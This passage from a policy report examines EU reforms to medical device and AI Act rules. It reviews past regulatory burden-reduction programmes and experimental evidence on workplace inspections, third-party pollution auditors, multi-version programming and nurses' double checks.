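In its evaluation of the MDR and IVDR, the European Commission found signs that the two laws had improved the safety and performance of devices, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. Some innovative and niche devices had also become harder to obtain. The Commission found that gaps in clinical evidence, and uneven assessment of that evidence, made it hard to show that the laws were meeting their safety goals.

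Lawmakers feared shortages, so they postponed the deadlines for older devices to meet the new rules. The MDR deadlines are now the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. One reason was a lack of notified bodies, since very few had been designated when the MDR took effect. Only 19 are still designated under the IVDR. Current law also requires notified bodies to renew certificates for products that have not changed, which the European Commission reported takes staff away from certifying new ones. Overstretched assessors may also miss more faults.

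Surveys suggest that device shortages are widespread, but they do not show how much the rules contributed. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which half of clinicians reported problems with device availability since the MDR began. In a 2025 survey of hospital pharmacists, half said that device shortages made it harder to give patients the best care. But the MDR took effect during the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted supplies of all kinds. Estimating how much the MDR contributed would require knowing why each product ran short.

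Manufacturers can say more about their own decisions. According to MedTech Europe, about 60% call administrative burden and the cost of approval the main barrier to launching innovative devices in the EU, and one in three now gives the EU lower priority for first approvals. It also says small companies are dropping whole product lines, including devices for patients who have no alternative. However, the association represents the industry and is campaigning for the reform, and manufacturers that drop a product may find it easier to blame regulators than weak sales.

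The Commission has paid for a more independent series of surveys. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports the latest round, which covers the period up to October 2025. That round received 213 usable replies, compared with 658 in the first and 254 in the second. Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies. The researchers could not calculate a response rate because they did not know how many companies had received the survey link.

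Trade associations helped distribute the survey, so companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Spain supplied 43 replies and Germany only 37, although Germany has a much larger device industry. The survey could also understate problems, since companies that have closed or left the EU are unlikely to respond. Only 57% of respondents said they had taken part before, so changes between rounds may reflect differences in who replied.

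The 152 device manufacturers in the sample had applied for 1,319 MDR certificates and received 772. The other 547 are not all backlog, because they include applications that notified bodies had refused and ones submitted too recently to expect a decision. Separately, BVMed's *Industry survey on the impact of the MDR and IVDR* (2025) analysed answers from 245 manufacturers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It is larger, but it covers only three countries and comes from a trade association.

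On balance, this evidence makes a good case for simplifying device law, especially for old products with small markets. It makes a weaker case for exempting medical AI from the AI Act, whose high-risk duties have yet to begin. How much those duties add to the queue in 2028 will depend partly on whether assessors can reuse evidence they have already seen.

### The size of the duplicate share

None of these estimates isolates the cost of duplicate requirements, and even the totals differ. Bonefeld-Dahl puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. The European Commission, using its 2021 impact assessment, estimates that providers of high-risk AI will spend €200–600 million a year, including verification. The two figures may differ in scope, but a percentage of either would mean little.

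A few clues suggest that duplication accounts for a modest share of the cost. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that documentation, record-keeping and providing information would cost about €8,000 for each high-risk system. Some of the most obvious duplication is in this paperwork. The estimate is old, may be too low, and excludes the cost of setting up a quality management system. But it would have to be far too low for duplicate documents to explain much of the €600,000.

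Companies that already follow strict product rules may also find duplicate requirements cheap to meet. One healthcare company told Kilian and colleagues that its existing procedures made preparing for the AI Act easier than it would be for firms new to regulation. Other experienced healthcare companies had trouble working out what the Act and medical device law together required, particularly for products that combine image processing with a language model. Clear guidance could reduce that cost without removing any checks.

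The Commission's consultations produced similar results. In its panel of SMEs, 30% named uncertainty about the scope of the AI Act and the applicable rules as their greatest difficulty, and 18% named access to standards and guidance. Only 8% mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplication. According to the Commission's Omnibus proposal, 106 SMEs responded to the panel, so 8% is at most about eight companies. Many of the respondents probably make no regulated products and so have no overlap to report. In a separate call for evidence, every group of respondents was concerned about how the Act fits with other laws, and businesses often asked for compliance with one law to count under another.

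Better cost data would not be hard to collect. A few dozen manufacturers of lifts, machines and medical devices could record the hours they spend preparing for each article of the AI Act, and note which evidence their sectoral law already requires. Such a study could still be done before the Commission's August 2027 deadline under the equivalence clause. Otherwise, the Commission will judge which requirements are duplicates without knowing what any of them cost.

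## Programme evaluations: what past drives to cut regulatory burden achieved

For more than 20 years, governments have run burden-reduction programmes, which aim to cut the cost of complying with rules. Their records can help check the forecasts behind the EU's current reforms. The same four questions apply to each programme: what officials cut, how much of the claimed saving anyone verified, whether officials counted the benefits people lost, and whether they measured safety afterwards.

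Most of the programmes removed some paperwork. But many of the largest savings came from tax, accounting and pension rules, and governments seldom checked whether the savings had been achieved. Official reviews focused on cost, with little attention to safety.

### The Dutch target

In 2003 the Netherlands began a programme to cut companies' administrative costs by a quarter, and later drives followed its example. Officials first estimated those costs with the Standard Cost Model. *The Dutch red tape experience* gives the total as €16.4 billion a year, or 3.6% of GDP, so a quarter was about €4 billion.

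More than 40% of that burden came directly from international rules, which the Dutch could not change alone. If ministers had left those rules untouched, they would have had to remove about 44% of the remaining burden to reach the target. The Netherlands therefore had good reason to want similar cuts to EU rules.

The Dutch programme to cut administrative burden tied reform to the annual budget and had an independent watchdog, ACTAL. The World Bank's *Review of the Dutch Administrative Burden Reduction Programme* called it the world's leader and judged it well on the way to saving €4 billion. Ladegaard, Djankov and McLiesh wrote the review at the request of the Dutch finance minister and concentrated on how the government had organised the work. The review is useful evidence that a fixed target and a watchdog keep ministries working on reform, but it was not meant to test whether fewer forms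 led to worse protection.

The OECD's *Administrative Simplification in the Netherlands* highlighted the need to cover a broader range of companies' compliance costs. Fitting a machine with a guard that a rule requires may cost far more than filling in the form that records it, but only the cost of the form counted towards the Dutch target.

The burden also grew back. In 2023, employers' organisations complained that the government often added rules and rarely removed them (DutchNews.nl, 2023). A government advisory committee had found that new rules added €400 million to compliance costs in a single year, while the government removed less than €12 million.

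### The EU's action programme

In 2007, EU leaders adopted the same 25% target, with a deadline of 2012. The programme covered 72 laws in 13 areas, including food safety and working conditions, so safety rules had no general exemption. In its *Action Programme for Reducing Administrative Burdens in the EU Final Report* (2012), the European Commission announced that it had met the target. It had estimated the original burden at €123.8 billion a year, and Parliament and the Council had adopted measures worth €30.8 billion.

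| Area | Estimated change in annual burden |
|---|---|
| Tax and customs | −€21,937 million |
| Company accounts | −€4,931 million |
| Agriculture | −€1,891 million |
| Transport | −€748 million |
| Working environment and employment | −€233 million |
| Medicines | −€101 million |
| Food safety | +€79 million |
| Six other areas | −€1,040 million |

Giving electronic invoices the same legal status as paper ones for value added tax produced €18.8 billion of this saving, or about 61%. That change was unlikely to affect anyone's safety. Workplace and medicines rules together supplied about 1% of the saving, and the paperwork for food safety grew slightly. The programme therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a government removes checks on dangerous products.

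The €30.8 billion was also a maximum, because the Commission assumed that national governments would add no requirements of their own, and some had not yet put the changes into practice. The invoicing figure depended on how many companies gave up paper invoices. The Commission acknowledged complaints that the programme looked only at administrative costs and ignored the benefits of the rules.

The High Level Group on Administrative Burdens, an advisory group chaired by former Bavarian premier Edmund Stoiber, reviewed the experience two years later. Its report, *Cutting Red Tape in Europe* (2014), recommended that the Commission measure what a law had achieved before proposing to revise it. Lawmakers changed the AI Act's high-risk duties before any had taken effect, so they could not follow that advice.

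The group also wanted public authorities to share data so that companies would submit it only once. This would remove true duplication without depriving any authority of information. The group adopted its recommendations by 11 votes to 3.

### Britain's offsetting rules

*Regulating for growth* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, lists at least ten UK initiatives since 2005 to cut regulatory burden. The first had a 25% reduction target, like the Dutch programme, and departments reported a cut of 27% by 2010, worth £3.5 billion a year.

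Businesses noticed little difference. Partway through the programme, the National Audit Office's *The Administrative Burdens Reduction Programme, 2008* (2008) found that they had not reported spending less time on compliance. *NAO finds government will miss red tape cutting targets* (Logan, 2008) cited a survey, based on more than 2,000 interviews, in which two in five employers thought compliance had become more time-consuming and only 1% thought it took less time. New rules may have added more work than the programme removed, or employers may have overlooked the forms that disappeared. The auditors also warned that departments had estimated savings inconsistently and with little outside validation.

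In 2011 the government introduced a "one-in, one-out" rule, which required a department that imposed a new cost on business to remove an equal cost elsewhere. Ministers raised the ratio to two-for-one in 2013 and three-for-one in 2016.

The UK government estimated that it saved businesses £10 billion between 2010 and 2015. According to the National Audit Office's *The Business Impact Target* (2016), ten decisions produced over 90% of that saving. One changed the inflation index used to increase pensions. If employers saved money because pensions rose more slowly, the saving was a transfer from pensioners rather than a gain in efficiency. Another decision reduced audit requirements for small companies, which removed either waste or a safeguard, depending on how many errors the audits would have caught.

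An independent committee checked the forecasts before decisions took effect, and the auditors considered its work thorough. By June 2016, however, departments had completed independently assessed reviews of only two of the 83 decisions they made in 2011 that counted under the scheme. The £10 billion is therefore mostly a forecast. The National Audit Office had already warned in 2011 that departments did not routinely evaluate rules once they were in force.

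Officials were supposed to consider what the public might lose, but in 2014 the committee found that departments had done so rigorously in only a third of the assessments it examined. It had no power to fail the others on that ground. Seven of the 14 departments involved told the auditors that deregulation conflicted with their other policy aims.

By mid-2016, the government had counted £0.9 billion in savings towards its Business Impact Target, which covered the years from 2015, but had left out £8.3 billion in new costs, about half of them from a higher minimum wage. Public Finance's *Ministers accused of ‘creative accounting’ in efforts to cut business regulation* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee traced almost all of the saving to a five pence charge for plastic bags. The charge was a new rule for shops, but the government counted the revenue it brought them as a reduction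 in regulatory burden.

In the 2019 Parliament, ministers promised only to stop the burden from growing. New rules had nonetheless added £17 billion a year to businesses' direct costs by August 2023, when the government was abandoning the target. Neither of the two departments now in charge of regulatory reform has formally evaluated why some earlier programmes worked better than others.

### Fewer workplace inspections

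A British decision of 2011 bears more directly on safety because it cut inspections rather than paperwork. The government announced that the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, would carry out about a third fewer proactive inspections, meaning those not prompted by an accident or complaint. This was a reduction of some 11,000 a year. The plan ended these inspections in lower-risk businesses such as light engineering, and also in farming, quarrying and health care, where the risks were greater but officials doubted that inspections did much good.

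Companies saved the time they would have spent with inspectors, and the regulator needed fewer staff while ministers were cutting its budget. Neither saving accounts for any injuries that an inspector would have prevented by finding an unguarded machine.

Britain's rate of fatal injuries at work was already falling, and it did not jump after 2011. This is only mildly reassuring, because with roughly 150 deaths a year, chance alone can easily move the total by 20 or more in either direction. If the cut in inspections had caused 15 extra deaths a year, a rise of 10%, the increase might not have been visible in the annual figures. Employment was also shifting between industries with different risks, which could have affected the rate. A better test would compare workplaces that lost inspections with similar ones that kept them, and randomised studies of inspections do this best.

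### Offsetting rules in Canada and the United States

Canada introduced a one-for-one rule in 2012 and wrote it into law in 2015. When a new regulation adds to companies' administrative costs, ministers must remove an equal amount of cost from existing regulations. Under the law, the rule must not compromise public health or safety, and ministers can exempt a regulation for that reason.

Canada's rule covers only paperwork. A department that required stronger guards on a machine would have to offset the cost of any related record-keeping, but not the cost of the guards. This limits both the danger to safety and the amount companies can save.

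The American versions go further. In January 2017, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify two regulations to eliminate for each new one. The order exempted military, national security and foreign affairs rules, and the White House budget office could grant waivers in emergencies, but there was no general exemption for safety. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. In January 2025, Trump issued a new order that raised the ratio to ten-for-one and added exemptions for homeland security and immigration, but again none for safety as a whole.

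By 2020 the budget office had reported savings of nearly $200 billion under the first order. A large share came from relaxing fuel-economy standards for cars. Carmakers would spend less on technology and drivers would spend more on fuel, but the total counted only the carmakers' saving. Agencies still had to estimate lost benefits when they analysed an individual major rule, but those losses did not reduce the reported total.

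Offsetting can also weaken protection even when no useful rule is repealed. Suppose a regulator wants to require crash tests for a new kind of delivery robot but cannot find the ten old rules it must drop in exchange. If it gives up, the public goes without that protection. A list of repealed rules would not include the missing test, so an evaluation would have to look at the hazards that agencies identified but did not regulate.

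### Savings without safety data

These programmes set targets for cutting costs but no equivalent targets for safety. If a useless form and a useful check cost companies the same amount, an official could get the same credit for removing either one.

A small decline in safety could offset the savings without anyone noticing. The EU expected simpler workplace and employment rules to save €233 million a year. If preventing one death is worth €3 million, an illustrative figure, 78 extra deaths a year would offset that saving. EU countries recorded roughly 4,000 fatal accidents at work annually at the time, so this would be an increase of about 2%, well within ordinary variation.

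There is no reason to assume such deaths occurred. Most of the EU's savings came from changes that could hardly have hurt anyone. For the same reason, supporters of the current reforms cannot cite past programmes as evidence that requirements for machinery or medical devices can be removed safely. The British inspection cut is a closer precedent, but national accident figures are too crude to show whether it did harm.

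### One audit for five countries

Some reforms have targeted duplicate requirements. A company that sells heart monitors in several countries may have to show the same quality management system to a different auditor for each. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one audit can satisfy the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The manufacturer pays an independent auditing firm, which applies an international standard, ISO 13485, along with each country's additional requirements. The program therefore removes only the repeated audits and keeps the complementary requirements.

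The US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) covers a pilot that ran from 2014 to 2016 and describes two tests of its audit reports. In one, assessors sampled 108 of the 172 reports and found that 88% met the programme's requirements for format and content, against a target of 70%.

In the second, harder test, four regulators each read the same 61 reports and judged whether they could base decisions on them. Canada did not take part because it relies on certificates instead of the reports. Only 36 of the reports, or 59%, were usable by all four regulators, against a target of 80%. Three of the four met the target individually, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from one country's needs. Many of the inadequate reports became usable once the auditors supplied more information. The organisers also revised the report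 template.

The organisers had also planned to check whether regulators who read the same evidence reached the same conclusions, but dropped this test because the regulators apply different legal criteria. None of the evaluation's remaining criteria measured what companies paid, how many faults auditors missed or whether devices became safer. Measuring missed faults would have required sending a second team to some of the same factories.

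Missed faults matter more under a shared audit. According to King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection*, the FDA skips routine surveillance inspections of companies in the programme, though it can still inspect when it has a specific concern. One auditor's mistake can therefore go unnoticed in five countries. The regulators partly compensate by supervising the auditors. During the pilot, they raised from one to three the number of audits they must watch before recognising an auditing firm.

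### Who saved money from the single audit

Canada made MDSAP compulsory in January 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices, while the other four countries kept it voluntary. *Barrier to Entry* (Kokavec, Meisami and Rotenberg, 2026) puts audit fees at $35,000 to $80,000 a year, often two to three times those under Canada's previous scheme. The figures come from a consultancy's white paper, so they are indicative at best.

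Some companies can save money even when audit fees rise. Suppose the old Canadian audit cost $20,000 and the new one costs $50,000. A company that sells only in Canada would pay $30,000 more, while one that can replace four $20,000 audits with the new one would save $30,000. Removing duplicate audits helps only the companies that were paying for more than one, and Canada's decision made the others pay for a broader audit than they needed.

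Some small companies stayed out of the Canadian market. *Startups, Small Device Firms in 'Wait-and-See Mode' Over Health Canada MDSAP Requirements* (Mulero, 2018) quotes a consultant whose clients had dropped plans to enter it. Kokavec and colleagues say manufacturers of a sleep apnoea implant, which is available in the United States, Europe and Japan, told them the process was not worthwhile for so small a market. These accounts come from interested parties, but they are specific, and they show how a reform meant to remove duplication can reduce patients' access to treatment.

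Medtech Insight's *Health Canada Throws MDSAP Lifeline To Small Device-Makers* (2017) reported that Health Canada tried to help manufacturers with fewer than 45 employees through a 10% cut in audit time. If fees fell in proportion, a $50,000 audit would cost $45,000, still more than twice the old price in the example. A shorter audit also gives the auditor less time to find faults.

Incident reports might show whether the switch affected safety, but processing delays and a change in reporting rules make them hard to interpret. Health Canada's *Joint Audit and Evaluation of the Medical Devices Program 2013-14 to 2019-20* found the delays and noted that monitoring devices after sale received only about 7% of the programme's budget. It found no evidence that the delays had affected Health Canada's ability to keep devices safe. Canadian hospitals had to start reporting incidents in December 2019,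 less than a year after MDSAP became compulsory, and the evaluators expected that reports might double. A rise could therefore reflect better reporting instead of worse devices.

The delays have continued. Health Canada's *Évaluation du Programme des instruments médicaux de Santé Canada (2020-2021 à 2024-2025)* (2026) describes continuing pressure on staff who monitor devices and handle incident reports, which can slow the response to problems.

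### Aligning American device rules with ISO 13485

Before 2026, many manufacturers had to follow both the FDA's quality rules and ISO 13485, which other countries use. The FDA concluded in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) that the two were "substantially similar" and caused redundant work. It replaced most of the text of its own rules with ISO 13485, effective 2 February 2026.

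The FDA had good reason to believe these were duplicates. It had compared the two sets of requirements when it joined MDSAP and found that the international standard needed very few American additions. It also had several years' experience with audits based on that standard. When it changed the law, it kept extra requirements where the standard did not fit other American rules. The EU's Omnibus exempted machinery without identifying any such duplicates.

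The FDA expects net savings of $532–554 million a year, depending on the discount rate. In its economic analysis, it attributes these savings to companies that were complying with both sets of rules, which makes the figure a more direct estimate of duplicate costs than any of the estimates for the AI Act. The figure is still a forecast, and the FDA did not value the possible benefits to patients of getting devices sooner.

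The reform also lets inspectors read a company's internal audits, which the FDA previously treated as confidential. An inspector who finds poor risk management can check whether the company already knew about the problem. But employees may write less candidly if they expect an inspector to read their work. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a Johnson & Johnson lawyer as saying the company was being "more careful" with its wording in these audits.

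By early May 2026, the FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new rule. Inspectors cited problems with risk management most often. That could mean companies manage risk poorly, or that the new rule makes inspectors look harder for such problems. To learn whether the change improved inspections, the FDA would have to compare the faults inspectors find now with those found at similar companies before February 2026, and then monitor the devices in use.

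### The current British and European targets

The UK now aims to cut administrative costs by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year, by the end of this Parliament. Its definition of these costs focuses on extra burdens such as duplicated reporting and delays, and leaves out record-keeping that companies would do anyway. In principle, this makes the new target a better measure of waste than the older ones.

Officials do not have a precise baseline. They adjusted figures from the 2005 programme using wage data and a survey of businesses, whose answers probably included wider compliance costs. By October 2025 the government had identified £1.5 billion in savings, which nobody had independently validated, and considered progress "off track". The £1.5 billion is also a gross figure, so any new burdens will reduce the net saving. Of the legislative measures that departments had costed, 65% were expected to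 raise business costs overall.

The target excludes building safety rules because the government is reviewing its guidance after the Grenfell Tower inquiry. Those rules cost companies between £1.1 billion and £1.7 billion a year in paperwork. There is no general exclusion for safety rules. The government also wants regulators, including those for workplaces and medical devices, to become less risk-averse. The Public Accounts Committee's *Regulating for growth* (2026) criticised ministers for giving regulators too little guidance on how much risk is acceptable, and for having no credible plan to reach the £5.6 billion target.

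The EU aims to cut the burden by 25% for all companies and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones. The European Commission expects this to save €37.5 billion by the end of its current term. It estimates the effect of each reform package when proposing it. For example, *Progress on simplification* (2025), a factsheet on these packages, puts the savings from the defence industry package at €1.2 billion a year, including €710 million in administrative costs. National governments use their own methods, which the Council of the EU compiled in December 2025 from their answers to a questionnaire.

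Even by the Commission's highest estimate, the AI Act changes would contribute just over 1% of the EU's €37.5 billion target. The Commission expects administrative savings from the device reform to contribute more than 6%, which gives officials a reason to defend that reform as a whole.

A fair count would also include changes made after each reform is proposed. For machinery, that would mean subtracting the cost of the AI requirements that the Commission still has to add.

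## Experiments: do inspections, auditors and second checks work?

Experiments can show whether inspections prevent injuries, which Britain's national accident figures could not. If workplaces are chosen for inspection at random, those inspected and those not inspected should otherwise be alike, so a later difference in injuries probably comes from the inspections. Researchers have run experiments, or something close to them, on inspectors, auditors, programmers and nurses. None of this work involved AI products, but much of it tested the kinds of checks that the EU is now rearranging.

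### Random workplace inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

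They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because employers' own injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs, so recorded injuries may rise after a visit even if fewer people get hurt.

Inspections did not seem to harm firms. By 2006, 4.4% of inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment, payroll and sales showed no detectable change, though the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that each inspection saved very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. That figure depends on many assumptions and leaves out any firms that became safer because they feared an inspection.

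The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had picked but not the full list it had picked from. They built the comparison group themselves by matching firms on industry, region and size. Reviewers at the Department of Labor therefore classed the design as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The reviewers were reassured that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

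A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), had a stronger design because it examined a programme in which the federal agency, OSHA, allocated some inspections at random. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The programme covered workplaces with injury rates typically two to four times the US average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The two agencies got similar results, but both inspected dangerous workplaces, and the effect at safer ones could be much smaller.

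Levine also concluded that most of the rules were not costly and useless, because enforcing such rules would have hurt firms without preventing injuries, and the California data showed no sign of that. This is a fair point about the rules as a whole, but it does not show whether any particular rule is a duplicate, because a useless rule could easily go unnoticed in an average that includes many useful ones.

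### Where to send the inspectors

Extra inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 working paper on the same experiment, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but the regulator found no more of the extreme polluters.

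This is probably because the regulator already knew roughly where to look. When it could choose, it visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

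This also helps to explain why random inspections worked better in the United States. OSHA and Cal/OSHA chose randomly among workplaces or industries they already knew to be dangerous, so inspectors still went to places with hazards to find. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to pick the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have done nearly as well. These estimates are based on past data, and OSHA has not tested them by sending inspectors to the workplaces the model would pick.

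The evidence on targeting partly supports governments that want fewer checks. A regulator that drops visits to low-risk firms may lose little safety, and may gain some if the inspectors go to riskier firms instead. But exempting a whole category of product, as the EU did with machinery, treats the riskiest products in it like the safest.

Targeting also depends on good information. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The proposed reform of EU device law has a similar weakness because it relies on monitoring data to decide which medium-risk devices to review again. A few random checks would guard against this and provide data for better targeting. Johnson and colleagues could estimate where visits help most because OSHA had allocated some of them at random.

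### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audit

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a system of private pollution audits because official inspections were not working. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, much as a manufacturer in the EU chooses and pays a notified body. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years at 473 plants, randomly assigning about half of them to it (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

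Under the old system, independent engineers took their own readings at a sample of plants and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a news article on the experiment, 59% of plants broke the law on particulates, but standard audits cited only 7%. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

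For the plants in the new system, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

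Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. That estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants in the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so even with better auditing, a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to change.

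The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own. The researchers thought some of the changes would not work alone. For instance, a higher fee does little good if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor.

Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The threat of losing work, which can replace a second agency in Ting's model, did not stop auditors from misreporting, probably because hardly anyone checked their readings. In 2015, the regulator issued new guidelines that require auditors to be assigned at random,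 according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Separately written programs

Repeating an auditor's measurements works best if the second person does not make the same mistakes as the first. Software engineers could test this under unusually clean conditions. Some safety-critical systems run several programs, written by different people to the same specification, and compare their answers. Engineers who calculated the reliability of such systems had usually assumed the programs would fail independently.

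In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

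Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst got 99% of the million cases right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The shared faults occurred at both universities, and the specification had not caused them. Some parts of the problem were apparently harder than others, and people working alone made mistakes in the same places.

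A second program would still have been well worth having, because it would have removed about 98% of the failures. The published counts imply that an average program failed 702 times in the million cases, while an average pair failed together only 13 times. Fully independent programs would have failed together less than once, so assuming independence greatly overstated the pair's reliability.

The experiment used student programmers and one short program, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of the technique attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can establish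 that the versions fail independently. An assessor who relies on two nearly perfect checks therefore has to take their independence partly on trust.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that interest in the technique has revived because language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program. Versions written by one model may share more mistakes than those written by 27 students did. The same concern would apply if a notified body used an AI model to review software written by another copy of that model.

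### Nurses who check each other's work

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Johanna Westbrook, a patient safety researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, led a team that watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect, for nearly 70% of the doses. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), she reports that nurses did this for 1% of those doses and shared information while checking in 93% of cases.

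The required double checks made no measurable difference. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. But the study was observational, and nurses may have double-checked difficult doses more often, which would hide a benefit. When the policy left the choice to nurses, the doses they double-checked had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37. Perhaps the nurses knew when they needed help, or perhaps careful nurses ask for more checks.

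Workload and familiarity help explain why nurses skip the independent part of a second check. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, called the required second check "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

Two randomised trials used simulated patients and planted errors. In the smaller one, seven of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked caught the errors, compared with two of 22 pairs told to check singly. Many errors still got through, according to PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018). In the larger trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026), 82 nurses worked both alone and in pairs that had to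 check independently. The last column of the table shows what each pair would have caught if both nurses had been as careful as they were alone and had made unrelated mistakes.

| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Errors caught in pairs | Pairs, if fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

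Adding a second nurse helped overall, but only about half as much as it would have if the two nurses' checks had been independent. All of the benefit came from experienced nurses. For nurses early in their careers, the difference between working alone and in pairs was small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the shortfall was what Sagan called social shirking. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they checked first and knew that a colleague would follow. That drop does not explain the whole shortfall. If each nurse's detection rate had fallen by that much but their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught about 82% of the errors, well above the actual 67%. The two nurses presumably also tended to miss the same errors.

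In the beta-factor model of common-cause failure, the overall result for the nurses corresponds to a β of about 0.6, twice the value used earlier as an illustration. For Knight and Leveson's programs, β is about 0.02. The nurses' figure is inflated because it includes the effect of people making less effort when someone else is also checking, which doesn't happen with programs. Two human assessors are probably more like the nurses.

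Westbrook now wants hospitals to end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. She estimates that second checks took about 300 nursing hours a day in one children's hospital. Her article is more negative about double checks than the results of her own trial, in which pairs who checked independently caught more errors. Her argument is more convincing for the checks nurses actually perform, which are rarely independent. Nurses told her team that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

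One American intensive care unit for children stopped requiring double checks for most high-risk medicines, but kept separate procedures for chemotherapy and intravenous feeding. PSNet's summary of the results, *Evaluating independent double checks* (2024), reports that error rates and harm to patients did not differ before and after the change, and that nurses came to like single checking more. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing deregulation, because the unit removed a mandatory check and then measured safety. The evidence is limited because the unit compared two periods instead of randomising, and it relied on staff to report errors. Without the second nurse, there was also one fewer person who might notice and report an error.

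### How far the results apply to notified bodies

The Gujarat audits are the most relevant evidence on notified bodies because a notified body, like a Gujarat auditor, could attract customers by gaining a reputation for leniency.

The comparison is limited because Gujarat's auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of the measurements, and nothing in the European evidence suggests that notified bodies do the same. Device makers complain that assessments are slow and expensive, which would be surprising if notified bodies were selling cheap approvals. Notified bodies also have less need to win business by being lenient when customers are already queuing. That protection could weaken if the EU expands capacity and several bodies start competing for the same manufacturer.

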